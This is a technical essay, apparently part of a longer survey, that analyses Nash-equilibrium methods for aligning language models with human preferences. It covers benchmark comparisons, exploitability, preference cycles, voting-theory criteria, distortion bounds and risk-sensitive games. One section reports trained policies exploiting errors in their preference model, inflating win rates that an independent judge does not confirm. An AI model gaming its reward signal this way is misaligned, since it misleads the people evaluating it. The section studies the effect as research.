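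*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* reports that ONPO improves on the strongest baseline's AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. These are relative improvements, so 9.9% would mean a rise of about four points for a baseline score of 40. Across other models and benchmarks, the paper describes ONPO as better than or comparable to the baselines. ONPO trains twice in each round, so using the same number of comparisons as a baseline does not mean using the same amount of training.

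The earlier results for EGPO, RSPO and Nash Prox compare Nash methods with one another. They help a developer choose among these methods but do not show how much better any of them is than a well-tuned RLHF or DPO run.

### A benchmark has only one opponent

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers beat those of one fixed opponent. The equilibrium policy does not maximize this win rate. In the running example, suppose the benchmark's reference model always answers A. The equilibrium policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) wins 50% of the time, while a policy that always answers C wins 60% and ranks higher. But the policy that always answers C loses 70% of the time to one that always answers B.

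A benchmark can show that people or judges prefer a model's answers to the reference answers, but it can't generally show that the model is close to an equilibrium. The exception is when preferences follow Bradley–Terry and nothing restricts the policies, because one response is then best against every opponent.

Head-to-head tables are more informative because they compare a policy with several opponents. If any opponent beats a policy 59.8% of the time, the policy's exploitability is at least 9.8 percentage points. Munos and colleagues found that their RLHF policy was at least that exploitable, but they found no opponent that beat Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 more than half the time. That Nash-MD-PG policy could still be highly exploitable, because none of the other policies had trained specifically against it.

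Researchers could estimate exploitability properly by freezing each finished policy and training a new opponent to beat it. The opponent should start from a strong policy, because this kind of training can fail, as it did in the attempt to train a best response to μ. The test requires roughly one extra training run per policy. It would directly measure the property that distinguishes NLHF from RLHF, which AlpacaEval scores do not.

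### Separating the possible causes

Sampling new responses during training is one plausible reason Nash methods might beat ordinary DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Yunhao Tang and colleagues in which online methods usually beat offline ones. But iterative DPO and the online DPO tested by Calandriello and colleagues also sample new responses, so this alone cannot explain why INPO or online IPO beat them. A paper that compared a Nash method only with offline DPO could not separate the effect of new responses from the effect of the Nash objective.

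A better oracle is another possible cause. The ONPO paper cites a 2023 result in which a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters roughly matched reward models based on a 13-billion-parameter model. It also cites Ye and colleagues, who trained both kinds of oracle from the same base models and data and found that the preference model was consistently better on a standard test. These results do not show that cycles are responsible, because direct comparison could improve accuracy even if every preference were transitive. A preference model processes both responses together and can detect, for example, that one contains a fact the other gets wrong, while a reward model scores each response separately.

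The INPO experiments help separate the oracle from the algorithm. Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval score and then the Arena-Hard score.

| | Reward-model oracle | Preference-model oracle | Gain from changing the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3, 24.2 | 28.5, 29.6 | +0.2, +5.4 |
| INPO | 37.6, 34.7 | 42.6, 37.8 | +5.0, +3.1 |
| Gain from changing the algorithm | +9.3, +10.5 | +14.1, +8.2 | |

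INPO gained 9.3 and 10.5 points over iterative DPO with a reward model as the preference oracle. A reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, so the gain did not come from handling them better.

If preference cycles contributed to INPO's advantage, we would expect the advantage to be larger with the preference model. It was 4.8 points larger on AlpacaEval but 2.3 points smaller on Arena-Hard. With only one model trained per condition, the experiment cannot rule out that cycles contributed, but it gives no consistent evidence that they did.

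The equilibrium objective can matter even when preferences have no cycles, because with a KL penalty the regularized equilibrium differs from the RLHF solution even under an exact Bradley–Terry model. The two algorithms also differ in their loss and reference policy. INPO uses a squared loss, and its reference is a mixture with a weight of 2/3 on the previous round's policy. This mixture lets the policy move further from μ over several rounds. The benchmark tables do not include the KL divergence from μ, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from moving further.

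Zhang and colleagues also tested INPO without the penalty for diverging from μ. With the preference model, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.6 to 41.6 and its Arena-Hard score from 37.8 to 36.5. With the reward model, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.6 to 35.4 and its Arena-Hard score from 34.7 to 33.6. The penalty helped slightly in every comparison, including the two on MT-Bench, but most of these differences are about as large as the sampling error.

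Without this penalty, INPO approximates plain mirror descent, which can cycle and has no guarantee that its last iterate converges. With the preference model, this version still scored 13.1 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval and 6.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. The convergence guarantee therefore explains little of full INPO's advantage over iterative DPO after three rounds.

This version also beat SPPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 7.3 on Arena-Hard, although the two methods approximate the same update apart from the step size. They differ in their loss functions, pair selection and perhaps tuning. In these experiments, those details affected scores more than the choice between SPPO and iterative DPO, which made a difference of 4.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.4 in the opposite direction on Arena-Hard. Similarly, in the summarization study, online IPO clearly beat Nash-MD-PG,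 although both aim for almost the same policy.

More controlled comparisons have found smaller gains. Nash Prox had a 53.8% win rate against a version without its second penalty, but that penalty doesn't change the final equilibrium, so the result measures only the benefit of stability. COMAL, which does change the target equilibrium, had a 51.3% win rate against INPO, but its step size changed along with the reference policy, so the reference policy may not account for the whole gain.

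A cleaner test of the target would keep the prompts, oracle, loss and source of the pairs the same and change only the opponent used to compute the win rates. The generalized IPO loss by Zhou and colleagues makes this possible because the pairs and the opponent come from separate distributions. One version could use the current policy as the opponent and another could use a fixed policy of similar strength, so that neither signal weakens early. Running both versions with a preference model, and again with a reward model, would show whether the benefit of a changing opponent depends on cycles in the preferences.

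### Overfitting to the preference model

A policy can raise its predicted win rate by exploiting the preference model's mistakes. One sign of this is a large gap between the win rates given by the preference model used in training and those given by an independent judge. Munos and colleagues evaluated the same policies with both, and the table shows each policy's win rate over the RLHF policy.

| β | Training preference model | PaLM 2 | Difference in points |
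|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% | 25.2 |
| 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% | 17.1 |
| 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% | 23.3 |
| 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% | 16.0 |
| 0.625 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 28.4% | 5.6 |
| 1 (best response to μ) | 16.7% | 14.8% | 1.9 |

The preference model used in training favored self-play over RLHF nearly three times in four, but PaLM 2 rated them about equal. The two judges' ratings differed widely for all the policies that the preference model rated highly, and only slightly for those it rated poorly. We would expect this if stronger optimization exploited more of the preference model's errors.

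Some of the gap has other causes. The RLHF policy trained against a separate reward model, so it could not learn to exploit the preference model. PaLM 2 might also reveal errors that the RLHF policy learned from its reward model. The first column contains regularized preferences, according to its label, so differences in KL penalties may have changed those numbers.

Mixing μ into the opponent might reduce overfitting. The gap was smaller than in self-play at β = 0.125 but almost as large at β = 0.25, so the effect is not clear from single runs. If the effect is real, Nash-MD-PG could have outperformed self-play in this study because it limited the damage from an imperfect preference model rather than because it got closer to the equilibrium.

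### When the oracle and the judge share a bias

An independent judge detects overfitting only if its errors differ from those of the model used in training. In the first summarization study, the preference model and PaLM 2 were different models, but Munos and colleagues prompted both to act as an expert rater and choose the better of two summaries. The reward model used for RLHF instead scored one summary at a time. If the shared format gives the preference model and PaLM 2 similar preferences, the evaluation favours the Nash policies over RLHF.

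The problem is more serious in the EGPO experiments, where the same preference model guided training and judged the results. Those win rates show that one method optimized that model better than another. Part of the advantage could disappear under a different judge, as it did for self-play on summaries.

For MPO's safety tests, Wang and colleagues trained the preference model on a mixture that included safety comparisons from a Peking University project, and they measured safety with a cost model from the same project. Evaluation with GPT-4o, which is less closely related to the training data, also showed large improvements over the starting model.

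GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on the chat benchmarks. An oracle trained on comparisons labelled by GPT-4 could pass GPT-4's preferences for certain formats or styles on to the policy, and GPT-4 Turbo would then reward those formats or styles. Length control corrects only for the preference for longer responses.

The INPO paper's comparison with larger models suggests that style strongly affects AlpacaEval scores. INPO's 8-billion-parameter policy scored 42.6, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 40.5 and GPT-4-0613 at 30.2. But Claude 3 Opus led it by 60.4 to 37.8 on Arena-Hard, and GPT-4-0613 led it by 9.18 to 8.43 on MT-Bench. Preference training seems to have improved the qualities AlpacaEval measures much more than the ability to solve difficult technical problems.

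Zhang and colleagues defend AlpacaEval on the grounds that, of the benchmarks they considered, its length-controlled scores agree best with rankings based on human users' votes. That agreement holds across many models built in different ways, but it may be weaker for a policy trained against an oracle whose preferences resemble the judge's. Human raters could settle whether it holds for a particular pair of policies. Munos and colleagues describe human judgements as the ideal and PaLM 2 as their proxy. The main comparisons for INPO and MPO also relied on learned judges, so they do not show how often people would prefer the new policies.

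## Is the equilibrium the right target?

Benchmark scores can't show whether people should want a policy that no opponent beats. Without a penalty or ties, the equilibrium mixes responses only if no single response beats all the others, which requires majority preferences to form a cycle. The case for NLHF therefore depends partly on how often such cycles occur, and also on how well the equilibrium serves people who disagree.

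### How often do preferences cycle?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that any majority cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so researchers only need to check triples. But noise also produces cycles. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time (2 of the 8 possible outcomes). Consistent but weak preferences lower this rate only slightly. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model holds, y1 beats y2 60% of the time and y2 beats y3 60% of the time. Then y1 beats y3 69% of the time, and one judgement per pair still gives a cycle 22% of the time.

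Repeated judgements of the same triple can separate real cycles from noise. Under an exact Bradley–Terry model, cycles in the two directions around a triple are equally likely. In the running example, one judgement per pair gives a cycle 36% of the time, and the direction that follows the majorities is 14 times as common as the other. Such an imbalance rules out Bradley–Terry, but it doesn't prove that majorities cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and the cyclic part may be too small to reverse any majority. If C beat A only 40% of the time in the running example, A would beat both others, but the cyclic part would still be about 13 percentage points on every pair.

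Language-model judges are easier to test than people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used LLaMA 3 models to judge responses and counted a triple as intransitive when the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. It also varied the order of the responses, because many judges favour one position. Coin flips would make 25% of triples intransitive, so any rate measured this way should be compared with that baseline.

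Not all cycles in a judge's answers are noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model can hold several consistent orderings and draw on a different one each time. The model's pooled answers can then cycle for the same reason the three annotators' majorities do. Cycles can also arise when the criterion changes between comparisons. A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four cyclic datasets, of 216 to 363 instances each, from responses that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. These datasets show that ordinary ratings can produce cycles, but they contain only cyclic cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur.

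*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* cites a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as a real example of cyclic preferences among people. It also reports a simulation that divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. Real populations don't divide at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often their preferences cycle. The cycles among summarization policies involved near-ties, and confirming a 51% majority takes about 10,000 judgements. Little is known about how often people's majority preferences cycle over actual responses to a prompt.

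### What the cycle theorems count

The theorems in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* seem to imply that cycles are almost certain. They assume that each of m ≥ 3 labelers independently draws a strict ranking of n responses. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

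The probability that no cycle exists falls at least exponentially with the number of responses. Three labelers can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so if all rankings are equally likely, a given triple cycles with probability 1/18. If we split n responses into n/3 separate triples, these cycle independently, so the probability that none does is (17/18)^(n/3), which is below 6% for 150 responses. With many responses, a cycle almost certainly exists somewhere, but the expected share of triples that cycle is still only 1/18.

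A cycle among bad responses doesn't matter to the equilibrium if some other response beats them all. The paper therefore also studies the probability that such a Condorcet winner exists. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√n, and for large panels it approaches 1/n. The result covers the Luce model, in which a labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. All weights must lie between two fixed positive bounds.

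That assumption is hard to accept for a language model, since most possible responses are nonsense. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, one labeler in eleven prefers the worst response to the best.

The cycles in the theorem also come from the small size of the panel. Under the Luce model, a random labeler prefers y to y' with probability λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(y')), where λ is the weight. This is a Bradley–Terry model with score log λ, so the population has no majority cycle, and if one response has the highest weight, it beats all the others. A panel of three or five people is only a small sample of that population. A preference model for NLHF is meant to learn the population's probabilities, so it should average out these particular cycles as noise.

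### The equilibrium as a voting rule

The unregularized equilibrium is a maximal lottery, so it meets the Condorcet criterion, which requires selecting a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Swamy and colleagues (2024) call the same solution the minimax winner.

The Smith criterion extends this to cases without a Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. In the running example with the bad response E added, the Smith set is A, B and C. A rule is Smith-consistent if it selects only from this set.

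*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that the equilibrium is Smith-consistent when no two responses tie. To see why, suppose a policy gives some probability to responses outside the set. An opponent can copy the policy but use only the responses inside the set, rescaled to sum to one. The opponent ties against the part of the policy inside the set and wins against the part outside, so the policy isn't an equilibrium. (If the policy uses no responses inside the set, any member of the set beats it.)

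The equilibrium need not use the whole Smith set. In one of the paper's examples, four responses form a cycle, but the only equilibrium gives three of them probability 1/3 each. The fourth gets probability zero, even though it beats one of the others two times in three.

These results apply without a KL penalty. With the penalty, every response that μ can produce keeps some probability, so the regularized equilibrium satisfies both criteria only approximately.

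Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much these properties depend on the payoff. They replace P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some function Ψ, and again assume no ties and no penalty. The game is Condorcet-consistent exactly when

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, which makes the game symmetric. Both the ordinary win probability and the log-odds payoff, log(t/(1 − t)), meet these conditions.

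The criteria therefore only loosely constrain how often each response should appear. On the running example, the ordinary payoff gives (0.333, 0.167, 0.5) and the log-odds payoff gives (0.321, 0.154, 0.525). A payoff that records only which response has the majority gives each response 1/3.

Shi and colleagues use the same theorem to analyse errors in a learned preference model. If the errors never reverse a majority and every response ties with itself, the Condorcet winner remains the solution. For Smith consistency, the two probabilities for each pair must also sum to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. Engineers can enforce it by querying the model in both orders and averaging P(y ≻ y') with 1 − P(y' ≻ y).

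### Can a game match the population's proportions?

Suppose 51% of people prefer y1 to y2. The equilibrium always answers y1. Some researchers would prefer a policy that answers y1 51% of the time, and call this preference matching. When the Bradley–Terry model holds with scores r, the matching policy is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y'))

where the sum runs over all responses y'.

Under Bradley–Terry, every Condorcet-consistent game puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, so none can produce this policy. Shi and colleagues prove that other payoffs fail too. They consider payoff matrices whose diagonal entries all equal the same constant and whose other entries are a smooth function of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities. The function can't depend on the target policy or on the number of responses. No choice of constant and function makes every target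 policy with full support the unique solution of its game.

The restriction on the number of responses, n, is essential because if n is known, subtracting the ratio π(y')/π(y) for each pair and adding n on the diagonal makes the target π a solution. For a language model, n is extremely large and usually unknown.

The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, and including it changes the answer. Under Bradley–Terry, the average log-odds of y against π equal r(y) minus a constant. With the log-odds payoff, a uniform μ and τ = 1, the fixed-point equation therefore becomes π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which is the matching policy. Ordinary RLHF with the same μ and τ gives this policy too. With a realistic μ, both methods give π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y)), so the proportions also depend on the starting model's probabilities.

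Matching isn't always desirable. If 10% of people prefer a false answer to a true one, a matching policy gives the false answer 10% of the time.

### How much average utility does each method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, defend the equilibrium by asking how satisfied users are on average. In their model, each user assigns each response a utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y' with probability

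σ( α · [u(y) − u(y')] )

Every user has the same α (β in the original notation). With α = 5, a user chooses a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 about 99% of the time. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, but utilities differ between users, so the population need not follow one.

The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over populations. The results use the quantity

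D = (α/2) · (1 + e^(−α)) / (1 − e^(−α))

which is about 2.5 for α = 5 and 5.0 for α = 10.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about α for large α, at most D² | can grow exponentially with α |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D | at least D |

For α = 5, the equilibrium achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility, and no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee more when there are many responses.

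The proof for NLHF is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and α is ℓ = (σ(α) − 1/2)/α. For utilities between 0 and 1, this gives

σ( α · [u(y) − u(y')] ) − 1/2 ≤ α · [ u(y)/4 − ℓ · u(y') ]

We average both sides over users, over y from the equilibrium policy and over y' from the policy with the highest average utility. The left side can't be negative, because the equilibrium policy never loses on average. Its average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ = 1/D times the highest. The same argument works with a KL limit, where both policies must stay within the same distance of μ. With a KL penalty, the guarantee holds against every policy that is no further from μ than the trained policy.

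RLHF can do far worse because its reward depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose α = 10 and users compare responses a, b and c, with c about 22,000 times as common in the comparison pool as each of the others. Three users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a few users strongly prefer it, so the fitted reward ranks b above a. If μ produces almost no c, a policy near μ produces mostly a and b. RLHF then favours b, which has an average utility of 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for a. The equilibrium favours a, which beats b 73% of the time.

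This example requires a comparison pool very unlike μ. Developers often collect comparisons on responses from μ itself, and for that case Gölz and colleagues have only the weaker lower bound of about α. If the two responses annotators compare are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed α.

The guarantees also assume a separate, unrestricted policy for each prompt and unlimited comparisons. With finite data, the error term grows as the rarest response in the pool gets rarer, so the bound alone gives no useful guarantee in practice for long responses.

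### Strong feelings, minorities and chance

In this model, win rates partly reflect how much people care, contrary to a common objection, because users with stronger preferences choose more consistently. However, this effect levels off as preferences get stronger. Suppose α = 5 and 19% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Then a wins only 49.5% of the time against each alternative, so the equilibrium never uses it, even though its average utility is 0.19 and each alternative's is only 0.08.

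Changing the training method wouldn't solve this. Gölz and colleagues construct a version in which every comparison splits 50–50, so collecting one comparison from each user can't identify *a*. Collecting several from each user might, because the same people would keep choosing *a*. Asking users how strongly they feel might also work.

The equilibrium can also give a minority their last choice when a Condorcet winner exists. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* describes five labelers, of whom three rank the responses y3, y1, y2 and two rank them y1, y2, y3. The equilibrium policy always answers y3, which beats each of the other responses three to two. RLHF answers y1 when it is fitted to data in which every pair is equally common. The paper counts this against RLHF, but y1 is the first or second choice of all five labelers, while y3 is the last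 choice of two. Someone who wants to avoid giving anyone a bad answer could reasonably choose y1.

A KL penalty gives the minority's answer some probability, though not in proportion to its support. With two responses, a uniform μ and a 51% majority, the regularized equilibrium gives the majority's answer 52.5% of the time for τ = 0.1 and 78% of the time for τ = 0.008. The penalty also does not reliably protect minorities, because it pulls the policy towards the responses μ already makes likely.

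When the equilibrium mixes responses, two users with the same question can get different answers by chance. In the three-annotator cycle, each person gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite equally often. A model with information about who was asking could give everyone their favourite. The usual reply is that the model lacks this information, and that for any fixed answer, a majority would prefer some other answer. Randomizing at least avoids arbitrarily choosing one group's favourite.

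This mixture does not represent responses in proportion to their support, though. In the running example, C is the most common answer because of the large margin between A and B, and in the paper's four-response example, a response with substantial support drops out of the mixture. The randomness may be harmless for questions of taste, but for medical or legal advice a developer might prefer one response that presents the main options. The preference model can then compare that response with the others.

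### When the average hides bad outcomes

Horwitz and colleagues object that an average win rate does not distinguish a broadly acceptable response from one that some people love and others hate. It can also hide rare but serious failures. Their risk-sensitive preference games replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to a response's bad results. One such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. Another, entropic risk, uses all outcomes but weights bad ones exponentially more.

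In the running example, A, B and C all win 50% of the time against the unregularized equilibrium. But over the worst quarter of the opponent's responses, A wins 40%, B 20% and C 37%, so a risk-averse player would use B less.

A risk measure generally breaks the constant-sum property, because the two players' cautious estimates no longer add up to one. Horwitz and colleagues show that self-play with a single policy still suffices for a convex risk measure if adding a constant to every outcome shifts the measure by that constant. Their proof of geometric convergence also requires the KL penalty τ to exceed twice a number that reflects how much the risk measure distorts the game.

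The main version of the method applies its risk measure to the opponent's response. It doesn't address disagreement between annotators, because P(y ≻ y') has already averaged over them. A response that half the population loves and half hates looks the same as one that everybody is indifferent to. The general framework does allow a separate risk measure over groups of annotators, but the group experiments divided the data by severity of harm instead of by annotator group.

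The experiments used a safety dataset and counted a win only when a response was both preferred and safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, online IPO won 27.1% of the time without risk adjustment and 37.1% with the stronger of two entropic settings. The reported uncertainties are about 12 and 10 points, and this tail contains only about a dozen of the 100 test prompts.

The improvement was also less consistent than the paper's description suggests. Over the worst quarter of prompts, the risk-adjusted models did worse than ordinary online IPO in seven of 20 comparisons (five models on four types of prompt). The best setting gained 5.0 points on average, while the other four gained between 0.2 and 2.0.

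Risk adjustment also made the variance between responses to the same prompt roughly three to five times lower than for the starting model or EGPO. This predictability is useful for safety, but it may reduce the variety of answers that supporters of a mixed equilibrium hope to preserve.
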